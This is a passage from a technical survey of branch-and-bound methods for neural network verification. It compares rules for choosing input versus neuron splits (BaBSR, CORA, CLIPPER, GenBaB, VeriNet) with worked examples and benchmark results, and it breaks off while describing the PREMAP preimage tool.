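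The most direct method is to try every split and compute the bounds on both halves. This is called strong branching in integer programming, where experience shows that it gives some of the smallest search trees, according to *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* (2024). But it is slow, so verifiers estimate each split's gain instead. An ACAS Xu network with all 300 neurons unstable has 305 possible splits, so a single step would require computing 610 bounds. An MNIST network with 784 pixels and seven layers of 250 neurons could require 5,068.

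### Separate estimates for inputs and neurons

Bunel and colleagues' two scoring rules, BaBSB and BaBSR, both use a fast bounding formula by Wong and Kolter, which works backwards from the output much as CROWN does. The property to verify is that the output is positive, so a higher lower bound is better.

BaBSB scores inputs. It halves the box along each input i in turn, computes a lower bound for each half, f_i0 and f_i1, and cuts the input with the largest value of

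min(f_i0, f_i1).

Every candidate needs two bounds, so the time for one decision grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs.

With thousands of neurons this would take too long, so BaBSR takes a shortcut. Fixing a neuron's phase directly changes two terms of the bound: the constant in the triangle's upper line and the contribution of the neuron's own constant, b. It also changes terms from earlier layers, which BaBSR ignores. Let [l, u] be the neuron's range and ν the weight of its output in the bound, with the sign chosen so that ν is positive where the bound uses the upper line. The score is the absolute value of

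min(u·ν·b/(u - l), l·ν·b/(u - l)) - u·l·max(ν, 0)/(u - l).

The last term is the triangle's largest gap times the neuron's weight. The minimum is the change in the b term for the less favourable phase. One backward pass computes the scores of all neurons.

Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that these two terms usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar sizes. They recommend another method, such as a random choice, when all the scores are close to zero, because the scores are then a poor guide. The estimates may also get worse deep in the search, which Bunel and colleagues suspect is why BaBSR lost its lead over integer programming on the hardest problems for the smaller MNIST network.

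BaBSB's and BaBSR's scores are in the same unit, but a verifier can't compare them directly. In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2, and the upper bound on y before any split is 3. For either input, BaBSB's method gives an upper bound of 8/3 on the worse half, a gain of 1/3. BaBSR gives each neuron a score of 1, because b is zero and the triangle's gap is 1. A verifier that chose the larger score would therefore split a neuron. But the actual bounds after splitting z1 are 2 in the inactive case, a gain of 1, and 3 in the active case, no gain. In the active case, the constant of 1 disappears, as BaBSR assumes, but the slope on z1 rises from 1/2 to 1, which adds 1 back at the corner where z1 is 2.

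Filtered smart branching corrects some of these errors. It uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, then computes the actual bounds after splitting each one. Akinwande and colleagues describe a version with a small shortlist as the default in α,β-CROWN. A verifier could also add a few inputs to the shortlist and compare the computed bounds for both kinds of split. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats filtered smart branching as a special case of a broader lookahead method, but still describes branch and bound only in terms of splitting unstable ReLUs.

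Another reason inputs are harder to score is that they have no relaxation error of their own, as unstable neurons do, and cause error only through the neurons they feed. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out that neither an input's gradient nor its width is a good estimate of how much error it causes, and scores each input by its direct effect on the bounds of the unstable neurons. Rubies-Royo and colleagues had reached a similar rule through linear programming. Both rules rank only inputs, but they suggest that inputs and neurons could both be scored by relaxation error.

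### Turning two bounds into one score

Even with exact bounds for every possible split, the verifier has to combine each split's two bounds into one score. BaBSB uses the bound of the worse half. Bunel and colleagues mention that of the better half or the product of the two bounds as alternatives. A product score should multiply the gains rather than the bounds, because two very negative bounds also have a large positive product.

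Integer programming researchers have worked on this problem for longer. Their older standard was a weighted sum, five sixths of the smaller gain plus one sixth of the larger. *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) explains the weights by the view that improving both halves a little is worth more than improving only one. The product of the two gains has since replaced the weighted sum as the default in the solver SCIP. *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019) cites benchmarks in which the product did more than 10 per cent better. The product favours equal gains, and the weighted sum still does better on some types of problem.

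The table applies these rules to the first split in the example, for the property that y stays below 2.5. In the product, a gain of zero counts as 0.0001, the value used in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* (2021).

| | Halve x1 | Halve x2 | Split z1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the two halves | 4/3 and 8/3 | 8/3 and 8/3 | 2 and 3 |
| Gains | 5/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 0 |
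| Smaller gain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average gain | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
| Fewest splits in a proof that starts this way | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Halving x1 ranks first under every rule except the smaller gain, where it ties with halving x2. Splitting the neuron z1 ranks above halving x2 under the average but below it under the other three rules.

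In this example, the average favours the better split, z1. Splitting z1 settles one half and a split on z2 settles the other, so the proof needs two splits. Halving x2 leaves both halves open, so the proof needs at least three. The other rules penalise z1 because the bound in its active half is still 3. But that half is easier than the original problem because it has one relaxed neuron instead of two, and the bound gain doesn't reflect this.

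The penalty assumes that every later split brings the same two gains as the current one. A third rule from integer programming, the ratio rule of Le Bodic and Nemhauser, uses this assumption to estimate how fast the search tree would grow. Each unit of gain would multiply the number of final cases by 2.3 for x1 and by 8 for x2. With splits like the one on z1, the search would never finish, because one branch would never improve. In a neural network, the second neuron split can be quite different from the first, so the estimate is too pessimistic here.

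The threshold also matters, because a half needs only enough gain to prove the property. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* therefore caps each half's gain at the amount still missing, then divides the average by that amount. With a threshold of 2.5, the missing amount is 0.5 and the scores are 0.83 for x1, 0.67 for x2 and 0.5 for z1, so x2 is ahead of z1 again. With a threshold of 2.1, z1 is ahead of x2, with scores of 0.5 and 0.37.

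*Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (2025) reports a related difficulty in integer programming. When the gains are adjusted for overestimation, the usual product of the two gains can score a split that finishes neither half higher than one that finishes one of them. To correct this, the paper raises the exponent on the larger gain, which didn't help with unadjusted gains. So a rule for combining gains that works with one kind of estimate may not work with another.

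*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* uses its capped average to train a graph neural network to imitate strong branching without computing all the bounds. The graph network takes in the neurons and connections of the network being verified, and scores every input and every unstable neuron with the same function. If the chosen split achieves too little, the method uses a simpler rule for one step.

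On 467 of the easier CIFAR-10 problems, the learned scores reduced the average number of branches from 579 with BaBSR to 286, and the average time from 545 to 273 seconds. On 426 hard problems, timeouts fell from 41 to 22 per cent. In these experiments, however, the verifier could split only ReLUs. The paper's reasons are that input splits had done better only on small networks with few inputs, and that BaBSR, the baseline, also splits only ReLUs. So although a shared score for input and ReLU splits was available by 2019, these results don't test it.

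### CORA: shares of the output's size

CORA, the verifier of Koller and colleagues, does without bounds on the two halves. Instead it measures the size of the output zonotope, c + G·β, by the square root of the sum of all squared entries of G, written ‖Y‖. An input whose range has half-width r gets the score

r · ∂‖Y‖/∂r,

and an unstable neuron whose relaxation is off by at most e either way gets

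e · ∂‖Y‖/∂e.

CORA splits whichever has the highest score, an input at its midpoint or a neuron at zero.

Both formulas multiply the size of an uncertainty by its effect on the output. If the slopes of the relaxations and the other errors stay fixed while one quantity changes, the scores of all inputs and neurons add up to exactly ‖Y‖, so each score is a share of the output's size. Multiplying by the half-width also makes the score independent of an input's units, so an angle gets the same score in degrees as in radians.

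In the two-neuron example, the output set is 1 + x1 + β3/2 + β4/2, where β3 and β4 are the neurons' errors, so its size is √1.5, or about 1.22. The score is 0.82 for x1, 0.20 for each neuron and 0 for x2. CORA would therefore halve x1, which is the best first split.

The zero for x2 is misleading, because halving x2's range would lower the bound from 3 to 8/3. x2 cancels out of the linear part of y, but its width still enlarges both triangles. If the gradient included that effect, x2 would score 0.20, the same as the neurons. Koller and colleagues don't say which of the two gradients CORA uses. Another weakness is that ‖Y‖ covers every output, so for an ACAS Xu property about a single score, a split can rank highly because it shrinks the other four.

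Using a shared scale doesn't guarantee that the search finishes, either. When the property is that y is at most 2, a strip along x1 = 1 stays open after every cut of x1. With fixed slopes, x1 scores four times as high as either neuron in that strip, however narrow it becomes, so the rule would keep cutting x1 forever. The rule needs the same safeguard as one based on the worse half, such as a limit on consecutive input splits.

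Koller and colleagues compared their rule with one that uses the network's ordinary gradient at the midpoint of the box. The gradient rule also multiplies by r or e and ranks inputs and neurons together. But a neuron that is inactive at the midpoint passes no gradient back, even if a large error reaches the output through it elsewhere in the box.

| Test | Gradient used | Problems solved | Average subproblems | Most subproblems | Average time (s) |
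|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | at the midpoint | 183 of 186 | 8,581 | 430,403 | 1.8 |
| ACAS Xu | of the output set's size | 185 of 186 | 620 | 36,134 | 0.8 |
| safenlp | at the midpoint | 944 of 1,080 | 6,334 | 177,123 | 0.4 |
| safenlp | of the output set's size | 963 of 1,080 | 1,478 | 138,367 | 0.3 |

On ACAS Xu, the new rule reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 14 but the time only by a factor of about two, presumably because CORA processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. On safenlp, the number of subproblems fell by a factor of four.

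CORA solved as many problems as the best tool on four of the eight tests from the 2024 competition. It trailed α,β-CROWN on the other four, by one problem each on ACAS Xu and metaroom, 12 on the cora images and 117 on safenlp. Across all eight tests, CORA solved 1,616 problems and NeuralSAT, which the competition reports describe as splitting neurons, solved 1,641. These totals depend on every part of each tool, and CORA ran on a laptop, so we can't tell from them whether its mixed splitting is an advantage. At most they show that a verifier can mix both kinds of split and remain competitive.

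### CLIPPER: inputs, later states and neurons in a control loop

A neural controller in a feedback loop gives a verifier more places to split. The network takes the state of a system as input, such as a vehicle's position, heading and speed, and its output affects the next state, which becomes its next input. To verify 50 time steps, the verifier has to link 50 copies of the network through the equations of motion. These equations are often nonlinear too, so they need their own relaxations.

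CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, can cut the range of a starting state, which is an ordinary input split. It can also cut the range of a state at a later step, which tightens every relaxation that depends on that state and narrows the controller's input at that step. It can also split the controller's neurons. A rule called MUNI scores all three kinds of split together.

1. Place a linear function above and another below each nonlinear part of the equations of motion, and put the whole problem on a list.
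2. Take a subproblem and compute bounds through the linked steps.
3. If the bounds prove the property, drop the subproblem. If a counterexample turns up, stop.
4. Otherwise trace the bound backwards to find its gradient with respect to every state and every pre-activation.
5. Split where the gradient is largest in absolute value, put both parts on the list, and return to step 2.

If the list runs out, the property holds. Like BaBSR, Step 4 takes only one backward pass. Akinwande and colleagues describe MUNI as a generalisation of BaBSR and leave more sophisticated scores to future work.

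As they describe it, the score is the gradient alone, whereas CORA multiplies the gradient by a width or an error. The score therefore depends on units, so measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians would divide the angle's score by about 57. The score also leaves out width, so a very narrow range can score as highly as a wide one.

The gradient may also favour states over neurons. In the two-neuron example, the upper bound is x1 + 2, so the gradient is 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1/2 for each neuron. Because x1 feeds both neurons with a weight of 1, its gradient is the sum of theirs. An input or state that moves the bound in the same direction through many neurons can therefore score higher than any of them, even if most of the error arises at one neuron.

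Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems, converted to discrete time steps, and it solved ten. For six of these, it proved that the specification holds. For the other four, the specification is false, and "solved" means that CLIPPER computed a set containing all the states the system can reach. CORA, running as a reachability tool for control systems, solved eight, and the next best tool solved seven. CLIPPER was the fastest tool on most of the problems it solved, but CORA was faster on the three vehicle-navigation problems that both solved. CORA also gave the tightest final set on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER.

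An ablation compared cutting only the starting state with cutting both the starting state and later states. Each run stopped when it had 96 subproblems.

| Problem | Cuts allowed | Volume of the final set | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | starting state only | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86 |
| Unicycle | starting and later states | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 |
| Attitude Control | starting state only | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 |
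| Attitude Control | starting and later states | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 |

Cutting later states made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller, but took 25 and 15 per cent longer. With the same extra time, the runs that cut only the starting state could have made more cuts, which would have closed some of the gap. A comparison at equal time would be more useful to someone choosing between the two methods.

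### Whether mixing itself helps

Neither ablation measures the benefit of mixing input and neuron splits. CORA could choose either kind of split in both runs, so the drop from 8,581 subproblems to 620 comes from scoring the splits better. Koller and colleagues don't report how often CORA chose each kind, and on ACAS Xu it could have split inputs almost every time.

CLIPPER's ablation compares different places to cut a state, and its appendix reports that MUNI didn't choose any neuron splits on the competition problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the controllers' small size, since most of the relaxation error comes from the equations of motion. On Unicycle, for example, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that CLIPPER's results support cutting later states without showing whether neuron splits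 help.

The explanation fits less well with a second experiment, on an emergency braking system whose controller works from generated camera images. An earlier method had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 to need neuron splits as well as input splits, but MUNI again never selected one. Either the score undervalues neurons, perhaps because it gives higher values to widely connected states, or neuron splits wouldn't have helped. Forcing some neuron splits on the undecided cells would help to tell which.

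There doesn't seem to be a published test in which one tool runs three times with the same bounds and the same score, splitting inputs only, neurons only, and then both. The appendices of the two papers don't contain one. CORA could run this test by leaving one kind of split out of its ranking for the first two runs.

The safenlp benchmark would be a good place to start because its 30 inputs are too many for the usual rule to clearly favour input splits and too few to rule them out. Recording which kind of split the verifier chose at each depth would test the idea that input splits help most in large boxes and neuron splits in small ones. Bunel and colleagues found that the two kinds did about equally well on ACAS Xu, so mixing them can help there only if they do well on different subproblems.

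## Networks with smooth activations: cutting inputs or cutting pre-activation intervals

Neuron splitting has so far relied on the fact that fixing a ReLU's phase makes the neuron exactly linear. Sigmoid, tanh and GeLU neurons have no phases. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, tanh has the same shape between -1 and 1, and GeLU is a smoothed ReLU. A verifier can divide such a neuron's pre-activation range into parts, but the function is curved within every part, so each part still needs a relaxation.

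Input splitting needs no such change. As Ugare and colleagues point out, it works with any activation function, and it is still delta-complete. It is therefore the natural first option, but it is no more practical on images than before. For networks with many inputs, the alternative is to cut the pre-activation intervals.

### How much error a cut removes

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u], an interval of width w, and draw the chord, the straight line joining the two ends of the activation curve. If the curve's second derivative is never larger than M in absolute value, the distance between curve and chord at z is at most M(z - l)(u - z)/2. This is largest at the midpoint, so the curve departs from its chord by at most

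M·w²/8.

Halving the interval therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. M is about 0.096 for the sigmoid, 0.77 for tanh and 0.80 for GeLU. Because M is eight times as large for tanh as for the sigmoid, tanh intervals have to be about a third as wide for the same limit.

The chord bounds the curve on one side and a tangent bounds it on the other if the curve bends only one way over the interval. Sigmoid and tanh change which way they bend at zero, and GeLU does so at -√2 and √2, according to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026). If an interval contains one of these points, the chord may cross the curve, and the verifier needs other lines, usually tangents.

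The table compares the limit with the actual distance for a sigmoid neuron.

| Pre-activation interval | Limit, M·w²/8 | Actual largest distance from the chord |
|---|---|---|
| [-4, 4] | 0.770 | 0.141 |
| [0, 4] | 0.192 | 0.141 |
| [0, 2] | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| [2, 4] | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| [0, 1] | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| [1, 2] | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Cutting [-4, 4] at zero halves the width of the band needed to contain the curve, from 0.28 to 0.14, even though the maximum distance between the curve and its chord stays the same. That distance doesn't change because the chords of both halves lie on the chord of the whole interval. The band narrows because the curve lies below the chord on the left and above it on the right, so a band parallel to the chord has to cover both sides over the whole interval but only one side over each half. The limit becomes realistic once the intervals are about 2 wide.

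For example, let σ be the sigmoid and let y = σ(x) + σ(-x), with x in [-4, 4]. The true value is always 1, but a verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately gets a higher bound, as it does with TwinStream's paired ReLUs. If it uses lines parallel to the chords, splitting [-4, 4] into nine equal pieces is enough to prove that y is at most 1.01, and 28 pieces are enough for 1.001, but no finite number proves that y is at most 1. A margin a tenth as large takes only about three times as many pieces because the error falls with the square of their width. But the pieces have to be small across the whole range, whereas a ReLU needs small pieces only around zero.

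### VeriNet: refining sigmoid and tanh neurons

By 2020, the verifier VeriNet from Imperial College London was cutting the intervals of sigmoid and tanh neurons. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* started from the method in the latest version of Neurify. This method gives each neuron one linear formula in the inputs and records how much each earlier relaxation could change the formula's value.

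VeriNet bounds the curve with lines chosen to minimize the area between line and curve. For the upper line, it uses the chord if the chord stays above the curve. Otherwise, it tries the tangent at the middle of the interval. If that tangent also crosses the curve, VeriNet uses the tangent that passes through the curve's lower endpoint, which it approximates in a few steps. It finds the lower line the same way, with upper and lower swapped.

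When the bounds are inconclusive, VeriNet uses its record of errors to score each neuron by how much its relaxation loosens the output bounds. An error in the correct label's score counts once for every other label that could still outscore it, since tightening the correct label's score helps rule out all of them. VeriNet splits the highest-scoring neuron's pre-activation interval at the point where the neuron's output is halfway between its values at the interval's ends, then passes the condition for each part to a linear solver. It recomputes bounds only for the layers after the split neuron.

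On MNIST networks with 3,000 sigmoid or tanh neurons, VeriNet proved significantly more images safe than DeepPoly, which doesn't split. Henriksen and Lomuscio think the better lines are the most likely reason, so the result is only weak evidence that the cuts help. In a later test on other MNIST networks, VeriNet verified 65, 81 and 56 of 100 images on three sigmoid networks, compared with 30, 43 and 38 for DeepPoly. But on three tanh networks it verified 31, 30 and 16, fewer than DeepPoly's 38, 39 and 18.

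*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists VeriNet as complete, but Henriksen and Lomuscio claim completeness only for ReLU networks. They claim only soundness for sigmoid and tanh networks.

Another approach refines a sigmoid's relaxation only after it has produced a false counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this increased precision and ran much faster than giving every sigmoid a fine piecewise-linear relaxation in advance. It was presumably faster because most neurons never need the extra detail.

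### GenBaB: which neuron to cut

GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN, extends neuron splitting to almost any nonlinear operation. Shi, Jin and colleagues built it on the same backward substitution that α,β-CROWN uses for ReLUs (*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, 2024). GenBaB splits a neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u] at a point p into [l, p] and [p, u], and uses Beta-CROWN's multipliers to include these constraints when computing bounds. An earlier workshop version, *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2023), allowed splits into any number of parts, while GenBaB splits each interval into two.

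To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the bound that each possible cut would give.

1. During the first bounding pass, store the linear functions of the inputs that bound each neuron's pre-activation.
2. For a candidate neuron, relax its activation separately on each of the two parts.
3. Work out how the new lines change the neuron's weight and the constant in the output bound.
4. Replace the neuron's pre-activation by the stored functions, which leads straight to the inputs without passing through the layers between.
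5. Take the worst value over the input box as the estimate for that part.

BaBSR omits step 4 and ignores the change in the neuron's weight, so it overestimated the gain from splitting z1 in the two-neuron ReLU example. GenBaB would correctly predict no gain in the active half.

The estimate is fast because GenBaB, like Beta-CROWN, keeps the other neurons' ranges fixed after a cut. The relaxations in later layers therefore stay as wide as before.

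### GenBaB: where to cut

A smooth neuron can be cut anywhere in its pre-activation interval, unlike a ReLU, which has only one sensible cutting point. GenBaB chooses the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines over the two parts. For a sine neuron with the interval [-2, 3], that point is 1.52, whereas the midpoint is 0.5.

The next table applies this criterion to a sigmoid with z in [0, 4]. In each part, the lower line is the chord, and the upper line used for the area is the tangent at the midpoint.

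| Cut | Largest distance from the chord, left and right | Total area between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.141 | 0.559 |
| 1.05, where the output is halfway (VeriNet's rule) | 0.008 and 0.066 | 0.198 |
| 1.8, smallest area (GenBaB's rule) | 0.032 and 0.028 | 0.118 |
| 2, the middle | 0.041 and 0.022 | 0.124 |

For this neuron, VeriNet's rule puts the cut too far to the left, where the sigmoid is steep but not strongly curved. Cutting at the middle of the interval is almost as good as cutting at the best point, so optimising the cut's position helps little.

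Searching for the best point at every cut would take too long, so GenBaB finds the best points in advance for every pair of limits between -5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, and stores them in a table. If the table has no valid entry, GenBaB cuts the interval in the middle. Building the table takes 49 seconds for sigmoid and 82 for GeLU, and the same table works for every property of the network.

### Operations with two inputs

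Some networks multiply two computed numbers. An LSTM, which processes sequences, multiplies its stored values by the outputs of sigmoid neurons, and a transformer multiplies numbers when it compares parts of its input. A product x·y has no single pre-activation interval, so GenBaB cuts the range of one of the factors.

If x is at least a and y is at least b, one linear lower bound on the product xy is b·x + a·y - a·b. The error is (x - a)(y - b), so the maximum error is the width of x's range times the width of y's. Halving either range halves this maximum, which goes to zero even if the verifier keeps cutting only one factor. GenBaB mixes this bound with a similar one from the opposite corner and tunes the mixture in the same way as a ReLU's slope α.

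One value can also feed several operations. In an LSTM, a stored value goes into both a product and a tanh neuron, so cutting its range tightens both relaxations. GenBaB adds up the areas for all the affected operations when it chooses the cutting point. Its table for products takes up 800 MB even with coarser steps of 0.1, compared with 4 MB for an operation with one input.

### What GenBaB gained

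The main tests used CIFAR-10 networks and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its full range. Shi and colleagues removed images that plain CROWN could verify or that an attack could make the network misclassify. They kept up to 100 of the rest and set a five-minute limit for each. The table gives the number of images verified on networks with four layers of 100 neurons.

| Activation | No cuts | BaBSR-style score, cuts in the middle | New score, cuts in the middle | New score, optimised cuts |
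|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the right neuron to cut, especially for sine. Optimising the cutting points added eight verified images for GeLU but only one for sigmoid and tanh, which is consistent with the small gap between 1.8 and 2 in the example.

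The gains were smaller on wider networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 16 to 24 for sigmoid, from 4 to 22 for sine and from 27 to 39 for GeLU. The older score with cuts in the middle also verified 39 on that GeLU network, so neither of the new ideas raised the number there. The gain for GeLU also shrank when pixels could change more. On the 100-neuron network, cuts raised the number from 39 to 65 when pixels could change by 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. On a GeLU network with residual connections, which let values skip layers, the number rose from 24 to 74 at 2/255.

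On six of eight sigmoid and tanh networks for MNIST, GenBaB verified 1 to 9 more images out of 100 than α,β-CROWN did without cuts. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose on the other two, because those networks were not trained to be robust. The gains on three LSTMs were also small, at two, four and five images.

The results for vision transformers look much better, but little of the improvement came from cutting smooth operations. On four small transformers, α,β-CROWN verified 1, 3, 11 and 7 images without cuts, and GenBaB verified 49, 72, 65 and 56. These transformers also contain ReLUs, and cutting only the ReLUs verified 47, 70, 63 and 55. Also cutting the products, divisions and exponentials added one or two images per network. Similarly, on a benchmark that checks a network's operating plans for electric power plants, GenBaB proved all 22 properties that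 hold, compared with 21 when cutting only ReLUs with the new score and 16 without cuts.

Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with verification without cuts, with ReLU splits and with other tools, but not with input splitting. Their results show that cutting pre-activation intervals works on images, but not whether it would beat input splits on a smooth network with few inputs.

### Can neuron splitting be complete here?

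Ugare and colleagues write that for tanh and sigmoid, branch and bound with activation splitting "cannot yield complete verification". This is correct if completeness means always ending with an exact yes or no, but input splitting doesn't meet that standard either, as the example where y is always 1 shows. Delta-completeness is a more useful standard for comparing the two, and neuron splitting can also meet it under two conditions.

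The verifier has to keep cutting until every neuron's interval is narrow, including neurons with low scores. Suppose every interval has width at most w. The two lines that bound each activation are then at most ε apart, where ε is proportional to w². For any input and neuron values that satisfy the relaxation, the first layer's outputs are within ε of their true values at that input. In each later layer, the weights may enlarge this error, and each activation adds up to ε more. For a network of fixed depth, the output error is at most C·ε, where the constant C depends on the weights, so the error goes to zero at least as fast as w².

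Second, the bounding method has to impose the conditions from all the cuts. For example, a network might have one sigmoid neuron, y = σ(x), with x in [-4, 4]. On a tiny part of this interval around x = 0, the linear lower bound on σ is close to 0.5 + x/4. A method that minimises this bound over the whole input range gets -0.5, although y is never negative. Narrower parts would not improve the result. As with ReLU splits, a linear program or fully optimised multipliers solve this problem.

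When both conditions hold, the linear program for each case either proves the property or returns an input whose true output is within C·ε of the bound. Choosing w so that C·ε is below δ gives the same guarantee as Charon's input splits. Cutting each of n neurons into k parts gives k^n cases, which is impractically many, but the worst case for input splits is no more practical. GenBaB uses the multipliers, but its published rule doesn't require it to cut every neuron eventually, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it.

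There may be no algorithm that can decide every property of sigmoid and tanh networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that one exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function, which was an open problem when the paper appeared. *Verisig* (2018), which describes a verifier for systems with sigmoid controllers, shows that the problem is decidable for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

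### Controllers and transformers

α,β-CROWN's developers recommend input splits for neural controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds once, and finally splits the input box until it reaches a proof or a time limit. The inputs are usually the few numbers that describe the system's state. The function to bound may combine a tanh controller, the equations of motion and a second network, and include products and sines. An input split narrows the ranges of all these operations at once, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes in parallel.

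Li and colleagues give two common rules for choosing which input to split. The first is to halve the longest side. The second is to split the input whose coefficient in the function's linear lower bound, multiplied by its width, is largest. They often prefer the second rule but note that it doesn't always help. One reason may be that, like ReluVal's gradient rule, it can select an input that causes little relaxation error.

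Properties with no margin also arise in stability proofs. A common method is to find a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. V stays at zero at the target state, so there is no decrease there, and splitting could go on forever around that point. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, such as 0.000001. The relaxation error falls with the square of the box width, so boxes about a thousandth of a unit wide might be small enough, depending on the functions involved.

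Recent work on transformers has focused more on tighter relaxations than on cuts. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) develops tighter bounds for the dot products in attention, the step where a transformer compares parts of its input. Attention then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to compute exact bounds on a weighted sum of these outputs when each score has a known range. The extreme values occur with each score at either the top or bottom of its range, and after sorting, the number of combinations to check grows only linearly with the number of scores.

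On small attention models for images, this matched or beat branch-and-bound baselines with a fraction of the computation. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. Tightening it further requires either information about how the scores depend on each other or narrower ranges, which cuts can provide.

### Which intervals to cut

A rough estimate shows how the choice depends on the number of inputs. As before, halving one of n equally important inputs narrows a first-layer neuron's interval by a fraction 1/(2n). The limit M·w²/8 then falls by about 1/n, or more exactly by 19 per cent for 5 inputs and 0.03 per cent for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Halving one neuron's interval lowers its limit by 75 per cent and leaves the other neurons' limits unchanged. If N neurons contribute equally to the error in the output, this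 cut removes 0.75/N of the total error.

By this estimate, a neuron cut removes more error than an input cut only if the error comes from fewer than about 4 neurons in a network with 5 inputs, or fewer than about 2,300 in a network with 3,072 inputs. GenBaB's gains on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, since they were large with 400 neurons and smaller with 2,000. However, wider networks may also have looser bounds to begin with, and the estimate ignores deeper layers, where an input cut helps too.

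Input splits are therefore the better default for controllers with a handful of inputs, unless nearly all the error comes from one or two neurons or products. With many inputs, neuron splits are preferable, and they work best when a few neurons cause most of the error. A verifier can also use both. CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, already allows splits of a controller's pre-activation intervals as well as the system's states. Running α,β-CROWN once with each kind of split on the same tanh controllers would be a simple test of these recommendations.

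## Choosing the split when computing preimages

A verifier gives a yes-or-no answer, and a single bad input is enough for a "no". Sometimes it is more useful to know the preimage of certain outputs, which is the set of all inputs that lead to them, or what share of inputs it contains. For a collision-avoidance network, the preimage of "clear of conflict" is the set of encounters in which the network gives that advice.

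If linear inequalities define the output set, the exact preimage of a ReLU network is a union of polytopes (regions with flat faces), with up to one for each combination of phases. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that finding all these polytopes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula. Most methods therefore approximate the preimage from inside, with polytopes that contain only inputs in the preimage, or from outside, with polytopes that together contain all such inputs. Coverage is the approximation's volume divided by the preimage's, so it is at most 1 from inside and at least 1 from outside.

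### Why volume changes the choice

In the two-neuron example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), and the input region is a square of area 4. The inputs with y ≤ 1 have an area of 2.75. Before any split, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which guarantees y ≤ 1 only on the edge x1 = -1. The inside approximation therefore starts with an area of zero. The table shows the area it would cover after each possible first split.

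| First split | Area covered in each part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x1 at 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| x2 at 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| z1 at 0 | 1 and 0.33 | 1.33 |

Splitting the neuron z1 is now the best choice, although it had no value under a score based on the worse half. The volumes of the two parts can be added, so there is no need to choose between a minimum, an average and a product, as there was for bound gains.

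The order in which the halves are handled also changes. After x1 is split at 0, the right half has the worse upper bound on y, at 8/3 compared with 4/3 for the left. But the left half is missing more area, 1 compared with 0.75, so a method that aims for volume would work on the left half first.

### How PREMAP builds its approximation

*PREMAP* describes a tool of the same name that adapts branch and bound to this aim. For an inside approximation, it works as follows.

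1. Write the output set as inequalities g_i ≥ 0, and compute a linear lower bound on each g_i over the current region, as CROWN does.
2. Keep the inputs in the region where all these lower bounds are at least 0. They form one polytope inside the preimage.
3. Tune the slopes α of the relaxation to enlarge the polytope.
4. Sample points in each region to estimate how much of the preimage its polytope misses, and take the region that misses the most.
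5. Split that region in two and repeat steps 1 to 3 on both parts.
6. Stop at the target coverage or at a limit on the number of rounds.

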